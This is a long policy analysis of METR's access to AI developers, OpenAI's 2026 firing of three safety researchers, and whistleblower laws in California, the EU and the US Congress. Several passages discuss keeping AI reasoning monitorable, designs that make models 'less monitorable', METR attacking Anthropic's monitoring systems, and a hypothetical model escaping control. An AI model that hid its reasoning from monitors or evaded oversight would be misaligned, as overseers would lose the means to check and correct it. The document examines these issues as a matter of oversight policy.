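Developers have given METR more access as they have come to know it better. It worked on early tests of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, began reviewing Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models in 2025, and spent three weeks attacking the company's monitoring systems in early 2026. Anthropic gave METR's staff desks and laptops only after that.

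To earn this trust, METR labels documents with one of six confidentiality levels, keeps sensitive projects separate even from its own staff, and trains new employees with mock questioning, as METR (2026) explained in February. It also warns staff about less obvious leaks, such as betting on prediction markets using what they know from work. These precautions matter more because METR works with competing companies, and a developer could reasonably fear that its secrets will reach a rival through a shared evaluator.

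In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to get internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, and it published an account of both incidents (METR, 2026). The account gave nervous companies a reason to hesitate to work with METR, but it was also evidence that METR would tell them about a worse breach.

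The terms of METR's engagements show that deeper access has not always brought greater freedom to publish.

| Engagement | What METR could see | The company's power over publication | Whether METR could reveal redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February to March | Internal models and non-public information | Could leave silently or redact its own non-public information, but not veto the report | Yes, but METR noted only those it considered highly relevant |
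| OpenAI monitoring pilot, July to August | Code, documents and some technical staff | Agreed to a broad public summary only, and could redact it | No |
| Anthropic acceleration assessment, August to October | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact anything non-public | Yes, including whether findings depended on them |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact anything | METR reported that there were none |
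| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Narrowly defined redactions and no veto | Yes, and METR can dispute them |

Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the assessment for which METR saw extensive internal data, but nothing from the review for which METR read only a risk report. The public therefore can't measure transparency by how much a company shows its evaluator. The difference doesn't prove that access made METR weaker, because an evaluator that sees more secrets will naturally have more of them in its draft.

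Dependence is harder to observe than redaction, because it affects what an evaluator chooses not to write. Suppose an evaluator puts a value of v on publishing a critical finding and a value of A on future access. If publication raises the chance of losing that access by q, the evaluator should publish when

v > q × A

Suppose an evaluator with shallow access values publishing a finding at v = 1 and its continued access at A = 4, and publishing carries a q = 0.15 chance of losing that access. The expected loss is 0.6, so it publishes. If the company lets it see much more and A rises to 10, the expected loss from publishing the same finding rises to 1.5, so it keeps quiet. Even an evaluator that cares only about safety could reason this way, because it may honestly believe that its next visit will do more good than publishing one awkward paragraph.

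But deeper access also leads to more important findings. If the evaluator discovers something worth 3, it should publish even when A is 10. METR's conduct fits this pattern reasonably well. In the pilot it gave up claims that it thought mattered little, and in November it published an important finding about the risk reports. Under this model, the main danger therefore seems to be that smaller omissions, each sensible at the time, add up and leave readers with too favorable a picture of the company.

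A developer can reduce q by promising in advance not to end the arrangement over criticism. Anthropic went some way towards this in its October terms by giving up its veto over METR's findings. Those terms did not govern the November assessment, which had begun much earlier, as McCandlish pointed out. It is also unclear whether they would have prevented the assessment's redactions. UA.News gives customer data, legal advice and model architecture as examples of what Anthropic can remove, and details of how AI speeds up research don't clearly fit any of these categories. METR had published no assessment under the new terms by late November, so outsiders don't know how Anthropic will interpret them.

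Using several evaluators, such as the four that OpenAI named in November, would also help, because readers would have reason to ask why if one was hard on the company and the others were not. But a company with four evaluators can replace one of them more easily, which raises q for each. Gujarat's re-checks suggest a better use for the extra teams. Anthropic could let another organisation read METR's full 100-page report under the same duty of secrecy, and publish only whether that organisation agrees with it. Rivals would learn nothing new unless the additional readers leaked the report. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress should obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

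### The White House accord and the Illinois audits

So far, developers have admitted evaluators voluntarily. In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord has no legal force, and a company could arguably satisfy that pledge with an evaluator that sees little and needs permission to publish. Anthropic has set itself a higher standard, under which evaluators should neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part, but it is harder to see how a team that works on Anthropic's computers, in Anthropic's offices, could be fully independent operationally.

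Illinois law will require audits from 2028. Compulsory audits would prevent developers from quietly ending outside evaluation, and evaluators would have less fear of losing access, since a developer that dismissed one auditor would have to find another. But Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, and they produced mostly false readings while factories chose and paid their auditors. If AI developers can choose their own auditors, the law will not make the audits honest. A state agency could instead assign auditors from an approved list, pay them from a fund that every developer contributes to, and have a second team repeat part of the work.

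Three years of METR's engagements also suggest that the law will have to decide who controls publication. An auditor could give a regulator its full report and leave trade secrets out of the public version, so that somebody with the power to act would still see the evidence. Redactions would then do much less damage, provided that companies trust the regulator to keep secrets.

### Interviews with staff

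An evaluator has to know what to ask for, however good its legal rights. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR got most of the data it wanted from Anthropic, but described its flow of information as "relatively narrow" and said that Anthropic had refused a small number of requests. It worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected and analysed data and gave feedback on its work. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more than they did about measuring how much AI was speeding up development there. It therefore relied on Anthropic's own experts to help it examine the company, as a board relies on its chief executive. The interviews covered a wide range of agreed topics but left out particularly sensitive ones.

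Private conversations with other employees are a way around this, so METR made them one of its conditions in October. An engineer who knows that a test went wrong can tell an evaluator which file to request, but she will do so only if she thinks her employer won't find out or won't mind. Anonymity is hard to guarantee when only five people know a fact, because the evaluator's next document request may reveal that one of them has talked. Anthropic's encouragement to share information freely should help if its staff believe it. OpenAI's staff had reason to be more cautious, because one of the three safety researchers the company dismissed in 2026 had been METR's contact there.

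## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, 2026

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. About five weeks after METR published its findings, OpenAI fired him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in separate meetings that all began at 2 p.m. OpenAI says the three researchers mishandled sensitive information. They say the company punished them for pressing safety concerns and working closely with outsiders. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so the reasons for the firings are much less clear than the order of events.

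### Readable reasoning and the people who defended it

Since late 2024, many of the most capable models have written out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Overseers can read it to see what a model is planning, as OpenAI's researchers did when they reconstructed the Hugging Face attack. Overseers would lose that evidence if models did more of their reasoning in calculations that nobody can read.

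In 2025 Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that AI companies should preserve this window. Wang was a co-author, as were senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Korbak, Wang and Balesni later described their jobs at OpenAI in a letter to the company, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak helped investigate why reasoning had become harder to monitor in Astra-class models. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, studied misaligned behaviour and worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang co-led the work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development. The staff petition of July 2026 used the term, and according to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed it.

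That summer, staff at several developers were discussing designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal reconstruction republished by Hindustan Times, reports that Balesni posted a link to the draft in an internal channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and that by August Balesni and others at the company had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

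Korbak was dealing with Greenblatt too, because METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs. They communicated through OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak had argued inside the company that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, who runs research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. By their own accounts, two of the three researchers had a legitimate reason to talk to Greenblatt, whom OpenAI would soon suspect of a leak.

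### The leak investigation

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that a new technique made Astra more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", but also worried publicly about setting off a race to build models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI launched Astra two days later and disclosed that it was "less monitorable". Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, demanded an explanation from Altman on 9 September, citing a public post by Korbak as the source for that disclosure.

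Within weeks OpenAI told its staff that it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators said they suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages with him. They found that the chats on some of the phones were set to delete messages after a chosen time. A week later the company fired all three. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October.

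Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

Balesni and Korbak say that OpenAI's leaders gave the disappearing messages as a reason for firing them. The company says that it had not approved Signal for work, but that using it was not the sole reason. Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If so, finding it should not have changed the investigators' minds much. For example, if 80% of leakers and 60% of innocent people use the setting, an investigator who thought there was a 20% chance that a researcher had leaked should raise that to 25% after finding it. But the setting also deletes messages that might have cleared an innocent researcher, so a company can reasonably forbid it for work conversations even if finding it proves very little about whether someone leaked.

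### Two accounts of the dismissals

OpenAI's research leaders gave the company's position in a public note on 9 October, which The Indian Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). They wrote that a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and breached trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". They said that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI does not dismiss anyone for doing so. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

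The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI and were not The Information's source. They also say the company never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Each reports hearing a different reason.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job |
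| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company did not have a problem with Wang's access itself. The company may have objected to how she used it, or it may have fired her for another reason.

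Wiblin thought the reasons were weak, and that they looked like pretexts because OpenAI gave three different ones in simultaneous meetings. The suspicion is reasonable, but a genuine leak investigation could produce the same pattern. Investigators searching several people's phones and accounts for one leak will probably find other breaches, and different ones for different people. A better test is whether OpenAI would have fired anyone else for the same conduct. If others the security team called in also used Signal with outsiders but kept their jobs, the rule alone cannot explain why these researchers lost theirs. OpenAI has not said how it treated the others.

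OpenAI had previously tolerated outspoken staff, which counts against the simplest version of the retaliation story. Mowshowitz collected some of the researchers' public posts from before the dismissals. Balesni wrote, as an OpenAI employee, that he thought AI more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI also made Korbak its contact for METR, which it would be unlikely to do if it were determined to silence its critics. It may, however, tolerate opinions more easily than detailed dealings with outsiders about how its models work. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

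No public evidence shows whether any of the three shared something confidential, what the further breach of trust was, or who talked to The Information. OpenAI has publicly accused them of mishandling information, which is a broader charge than leaking to the press. Outsiders also cannot tell whether managers' irritation with the three affected the decision. It could have, even if every breach was real, because an employer can use a rarely enforced rule to dismiss someone it finds inconvenient.

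### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The researchers published their letter on 8 October. They addressed it to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, and made three recommendations.

- OpenAI should keep its September promise to embed outside evaluators, and not use the dismissals as a pretext for backing out.
- It should preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models.
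- It should support open dialogue between its safety researchers and the rest of the field.

The researchers denied acting outside their mandate. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had coordinated with board members and top executives about their outside contacts. Anyone with access to those board members and executives could check this.

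A research leader had already told staff in a memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. In their public note, the research leaders said the company was finalising contracts with evaluators and agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". This leaves open what OpenAI would do if its rivals refused to make such a commitment, which is when, under the race model, keeping the promise would put it at the greatest disadvantage. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI would have expressed support for all three recommendations whether or not it meant it.

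The researchers had written to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, but the public reply came from managers. It addressed the recommendations but clarified little about the dismissals.

### The evidence that staff became more cautious

Korbak told the Journal that his former colleagues were now "afraid to talk to third parties" and to raise safety concerns. The three made a similar claim in their letter. Wang wrote that people inside the company were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit them.

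Nearly all the public evidence of a chilling effect consists of such reports, in which the dismissed researchers pass on what unnamed colleagues told them. The researchers have an interest in showing such an effect, and the colleagues who still contact them are probably among the most sympathetic. But employees who are frightened are unlikely to say so to a reporter under their own names. Mowshowitz noted that people at OpenAI had not commented. Fear could explain their silence, but so could legal advice or a belief that the company was right.

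OpenAI says that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. That could be true even if others have quietly stopped. The company could largely settle this by comparing how often staff contacted such organisations before and after September, but it has published no figures. The evaluators who now work with OpenAI may also notice whether its employees volunteer less information than they used to.

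### How an unclear boundary discourages permitted contact

An employee who doesn't know exactly what is allowed will avoid some things that are. She will avoid more of them when a colleague loses her job and nobody explains why.

In an invented example, conversations with outsiders range in sensitivity from 0 for a published paper to 100 for a secret model design. The company actually permits everything up to 60. An engineer values each conversation at 1 and keeping her job at 20, so she talks only if the chance that she is crossing the line is below 5%. When she has to guess where the line is, she thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere within a certain range. She assumes the company would always find out if she crossed it.

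| What the engineer knows | Where she thinks the line could be | Where she stops |
|---|---|---|
| The written rule | 60 | 60 |
| No rule, no dismissals | 40 to 80 | 42 |
| A colleague lost her job for something at 75 | 40 to 75 | 42 |
| A colleague lost her job and nobody knows why | 20 to 80 | 23 |

An explained dismissal barely affects her, because the conduct at 75 was far beyond anything she would have risked. After an unexplained dismissal, she stops having nearly half of the conversations she used to have, all of which the company permits. The company has not changed its rules and may not want this result.

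An employee with a job offer from another developer has less to lose, and so can take more risks, than one whose visa depends on OpenAI. The dismissals may also deter real leaks, since employees now know that the security team may ask to see their phones. But a dismissal with a stated reason would do that too. Someone who plans to give a model design to a journalist already knows that this breaks the rules, so being unclear about what the rules cover mostly restrains people who want to obey them.

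Engineers can't tell from OpenAI's assurances which mistakes could get them fired. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the company says it tolerates "good-faith mistakes". Wang describes opening the email as such a mistake. If she is right, the assurance is worth little. If OpenAI found something worse, her colleagues need to know roughly what kind of conduct it was before they can rely on the company's tolerance.

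The engineer may also conclude, more damagingly, that the dismissals were never about information and that the company removes people who become inconvenient. Even a precise rule would not reassure her then. Managers who search selected people's phones also risk the resentment seen in the experiments on control among agents who felt singled out for distrust.

### Why a company might say so little

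OpenAI has good reasons to guard its designs. A rival that learns how Astra works could save months of research. Anthropic, which gave METR far broader access, also excluded model architectures, which it said carried a high risk of leaking. Secrecy about Astra may also help safety. If a design makes models both stronger and harder to monitor, news that it works gives every competitor a reason to copy it, and Pachocki worried about a similar race. The researchers could share that worry and still think outside experts needed to know enough to argue against the design.

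Employers also have reasons not to explain a dismissal. A company that publicly accuses a former employee of misconduct may face a defamation claim, and any detail it gives can be used against it in a later lawsuit. The explanation might also reveal the secret the company is trying to protect. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and Mowshowitz accepts that legal, ethical and practical obstacles might prevent it from saying more even if its reasons were good. He also suggests that Leopold Aschenbrenner's case may have made the company warier. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly why it had fired him, and when he repeated the explanation in public, the company looked worse.

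These reasons justify silence towards the public better than silence towards the researchers. OpenAI would not invade Wang's privacy by telling her in writing which rule she broke. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the three directly, and predicted that it wouldn't. Fear of a lawsuit could still explain why OpenAI has put nothing in writing, but withholding a written explanation protects the company and leaves the researchers unable to answer the charge.

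OpenAI announced a significant breach of trust but did not describe it, damaging the researchers' reputations with a claim that nobody outside the company can check. It would have been fairer to them to say only that it does not discuss individual cases, although many people would probably have taken that as an admission that it could not justify the dismissals.

### Written rules, outside review and protected channels

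In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. This is the easiest remedy and would help most with everyday work. Even a strict rule can be better than a vague one. In the example above, a clear limit of 30 would still allow more conversation than the engineer risks after an unexplained dismissal.

OpenAI wrote some rules of this kind in November for its evaluator pilot. Apollo Research's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, prevent it from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Employees also need prior approval to speak with evaluators, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers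 worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story reposted by Head Topics. If someone not on the approved list contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must bring in OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people outside the list.

An employee on the list now has a much clearer idea of what she may do. But an employee who isn't on it and thinks her manager is hiding a failed test cannot discuss it with Apollo without the company learning that she approached them. Anthropic used the opposite default, telling staff to share information with METR unless it fell into an excluded category. That makes it easier for a worried employee to raise a concern, but it relies more on each person's judgment about what is secret. OpenAI's terms, as the company and Apollo describe them, apply to the embedded evaluators and do not settle how staff may deal with other outside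 researchers, as Balesni did with Greenblatt.

Written rules also leave management to decide who has broken them, so someone outside management could review the dismissal of safety staff, preferably before it takes effect, while the employee stays at home on full pay. The reviewer could read the confidential evidence and then publish findings on whether the employee broke a rule she could have known about and whether the company had treated others the same way. OpenAI would not have to reveal a design or defend itself on social media.

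The Safety and Security Committee could have a conflict of interest as reviewer, even though it answers to the nonprofit's board. If the director who discussed Balesni's proposal with him sits on the committee, that director would be a witness. An outside lawyer would avoid this problem if management did not choose the lawyer or limit the questions. The WilmerHale review of 2023 and 2024 is a warning because its published summary included no finding on whether Altman had been honest with the board. Review would also delay the removal of an employee who really was leaking, so the company would have to be able to cut off that employee's access immediately.

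A protected channel lets an employee take a serious concern to a particular recipient, such as a regulator or an evaluator, without her employer's permission. This suits an engineer who has discovered a hidden test failure. It would have been less useful to Korbak, who needed to exchange technical details with METR as part of his ordinary work. It also would not protect someone the company accuses of a separate offence, such as reading an executive's email.

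Written rules and outside review would therefore do more to address the problem in this case, and they work best together. A reviewer needs clear rules to judge against. If nobody outside the company reviews how the rules are applied, employees have to trust management to apply them honestly, and the dismissals gave them less reason for that trust.

### Questions from lawmakers

When the news broke, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers" (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman with 11 sets of questions. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether the company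 had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

The question about other employees is the most useful, because the answer would help show whether OpenAI applied its rules evenly. The lawmakers set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, and a letter from individual members of Congress does not oblige it to give one.

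The lawmakers also repeated a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the report, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. When OpenAI answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August, it did not mention these warnings. If the report is accurate, the two employees were free to speak up, as OpenAI says its staff are, but executives did not act on their warnings. Employees who see this happen have more reason to want someone outside the company to hear their concerns.

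California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack resulted from an internal culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is true, even an investigator who can subpoena documents may need an employee to tell him which ones to ask for.

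## Why staff stay silent, and what whistleblower laws protect

Employees decide whether to report a problem partly by guessing how others will react, and managers can't see the reports that employees were too afraid to make. Amy Edmondson ran into this difficulty in the 1990s while studying medication errors in hospitals.

### Why safer teams can report more errors

For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Edmondson studied eight units in two hospitals. Over six months, investigators counted each unit's errors by reading patients' charts and collecting confidential reports from staff. Edmondson surveyed the same staff about their teams and their nurse managers. The units that rated their managers and teamwork highly had more errors on record, although she had expected better-led teams to make fewer. The unit with the highest rate had about ten times as many errors per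 patient-day as the unit with the lowest.

She suspected that the well-led units were more willing to talk about their mistakes. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results then observed the units and interviewed their staff. He ranked the units by how open they seemed, and his ranking closely matched the one based on recorded errors. Nurses in the open units treated mistakes as normal and worth discussing, while nurses in the others expected blame.

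Eight units is a small sample, and nobody could count the undetected errors, so the study can't rule out that the open units were more careless than the rest. But it gives a good reason not to treat a low count of reported errors as a sign of safety.

Edmondson tested the idea more directly in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. She measured psychological safety with seven statements, including one about whether the team holds mistakes against people. Outsiders who relied on each team's work rated its performance. Members of psychologically safe teams asked for more feedback and discussed errors more openly, which largely explained their teams' better performance. She measured teams at only one company and at roughly one time, so the link could partly reflect success making people feel safe.

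Suppose one team at an AI developer has ten serious problems and its members report two of them, while another team has five and reports four. An executive who compares the number of reports will think the first team has fewer problems, when it has twice as many. If she also rewards managers for low numbers, she gives them a reason to discourage reports.

A developer can better estimate how many problems it has if an outside evaluator also searches for them. If the evaluator finds ten problems and staff had already reported three of them, staff are probably reporting about 30% of all problems. If staff reported 12 problems in all, the true number is around 12 ÷ 0.3 = 40. This assumes that the problems the evaluator finds are no easier or harder for staff to report than the rest. If the evaluator tends to miss the problems staff are most reluctant to report, such as those that would embarrass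 a powerful manager, the true number is higher.

### The Columbia shuttle

Staff can also speak up without effect. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers learned of the strike the next day and wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for pictures, none of which managers pursued.

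The board found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. The engineers couldn't prove it was unsafe without the pictures. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but he never sent it. He told investigators that he had already raised the matter and did not want to go over his managers' heads.

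The board spent much of its report explaining why managers were so reluctant. NASA had promised to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers had received a screensaver counting down to that date. Foam had hit shuttles many times without disaster, so managers had come to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem. Treating them as a danger to the crew would have meant delaying later flights.

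NASA's safety staff could have pressed the engineers' case, but they depended on the shuttle programme for money and said little at key meetings. The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded from headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. OpenAI has moved in nearly the opposite direction by putting its safety teams under the executive who also runs research.

### What is known about staff at AI developers

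Nobody appears to have published a study like Edmondson's on AI developers. The closest evidence comes from interviews. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covers a report commissioned by the US government, which found significant safety concerns among workers at some of the leading companies. One of the report's co-authors told Perrigo the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". The interviews show that some employees were worried, but not what share of staff were worried or afraid to speak, because people who agree to talk to investigators are not a random sample.

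Ratings of the companies' policies are more systematic but measure something else. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 developers on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A developer that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%. The weakest areas included the kind of independence that NASA's safety staff lacked. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the 12 developers scored nothing on internal audit.

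The raters graded published documents and warn that written commitments may not reflect what companies do. The scores are more useful for judging what an employee could hold a company to. Most frameworks say the developer "may consider" a step or will take it "as appropriate", so an employee who thinks the company has behaved recklessly will often struggle to name a promise it has broken.

### California's SB 53

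Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct, a gap the "Right to Warn" letter described in 2024. That September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broad AI safety bill and asked a group of experts for advice. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), named whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to make developers more transparent. SB 53, the law that followed, took effect on 1 January 2026.

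- It covers employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who keeps the computers running and happens to see a dangerous result may fall outside it, as may a contractor.
- A covered employee can report that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. She needs reasonable cause to believe it but doesn't have to prove it.
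- She can also report that the developer has broken SB 53 itself.
- She can make the report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her own superiors, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem.
- Large developers have to provide an anonymous internal channel. They have to update the person who used it every month and tell their directors and officers about the reports every quarter.

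*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to the law had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The limit on who is covered is probably the worst of these weaknesses, because people whose job is not to look for dangerous information can also come across it.

SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own safety framework. The right to report breaches of the law should therefore protect an employee who reports such a failure, even if it threatened nobody's life, which could make the right more valuable than it looks. But this protection depends on what the developer promised, so Anthropic's staff lost some of it when the company dropped its general pledge to pause. If a developer's framework is vague, its employees have less to report, and it can more easily argue that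 a report fell outside the law.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It applies to contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff as well as current employees, whatever their role.

The directive is mainly about breaches, but it may also cover a danger that no law explicitly forbids. Its definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, and it allows people to report reasonable suspicions about breaches that haven't happened yet. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public. A reckless training run might therefore break the Act even though no rule mentions training runs.

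The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People who work for or with a developer can use it to send reports and answer the office's follow-up questions anonymously. An employee outside Europe can send a report too, but she would have difficulty using European law against an American employer that dismissed her in California.

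### The proposed federal law

The United States has no general law that protects private-sector employees who warn of a danger. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with three Democratic and two Republican colleagues. The bill would protect such employees in the AI industry.

The bill defines "AI violation" to include any failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Staff could also report weak security that might let someone steal the technology. LawAI, the Institute for Law and AI, considers the danger provision the bill's most important feature, because an employee wouldn't have to identify a broken law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out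 that federal employees have been protected for decades when they report such dangers, and that courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic. They consider the standard much broader than SB 53's.

The definition refers to a failure to respond, so it may not cover the first engineer to report a danger, because nobody has yet had a chance to respond. Clearer wording would remove the doubt, though a court would probably protect that engineer anyway, since Congress is unlikely to want to protect the second warning but not the first.

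The bill would cover former staff and independent contractors. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that they would only need to act in good faith. The bill would forbid reprisals including threats, harassment, blacklisting and dismissal. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists Congress, the Justice Department and the employer among those who could receive a report, and reinstatement and double back pay among the remedies. The bill would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration through clauses that employees sign in advance.

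Congress has not passed Grassley's bill. In June 2026 he and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what they would do about AI.

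A broader federal law could add whistleblower protections but remove some that states provide. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a House draft from June that includes whistleblower protections but would override state laws on model development for three years. The override could affect parts of SB 53, depending on the final wording.

For now, some employees can use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff at publicly traded companies if they report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or violations of Securities and Exchange Commission rules. An engineer at a listed developer might therefore be protected when reporting that its published risk report misled investors about a danger, but might not be when reporting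 the danger without mentioning investors.

### What the companies' own policies add

SB 53 already requires large developers to have an anonymous channel, so their published policies matter mainly where they go further.

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Staff can use it to question how the company carries out its Preparedness Framework, as well as to report violations. Being able to raise questions is useful because many decisions under the framework are matters of judgment. Anthropic's policy focuses on breaches of its own framework, but Anthropic has said more than OpenAI about who handles a report.

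In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Employees can read a policy that is kept internal, but outsiders can't criticise it, and people considering a job at the company can't compare it with other developers' policies.

A company's promise not to retaliate is also hard to enforce if the company decides whether retaliation took place. Its policy can protect more kinds of reports than the law does, but an employee who relies on that extra protection again has to trust her managers.

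### A lawful but dangerous training run

Suppose an engineer at a large developer learns that the company is about to train a model with much less monitoring than usual. She thinks the model could learn to escape the company's control and attack computer networks. She knows of no law that forbids the run, and the company's framework lets management decide how much monitoring to do. The table shows whether each law would protect her from retaliation for telling someone. The European column applies if she works in an EU country, and the last column applies if Congress passes Grassley's bill.

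| Whom she tells | SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes, if her job includes handling such risks and the danger is catastrophic | Yes, if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act or its purpose | Yes, if the company has failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| A regulator | Yes, on the same conditions, if she tells the attorney general or a federal authority | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
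| An outside evaluator | No | Generally no | Probably not |
| A journalist | No | Only in limited cases | No |

California's older whistleblower statute would not help her, because it covers only reports of broken laws. States' general whistleblower laws tend to have this limit, though Sayidali and colleagues single out New York's as an exception.

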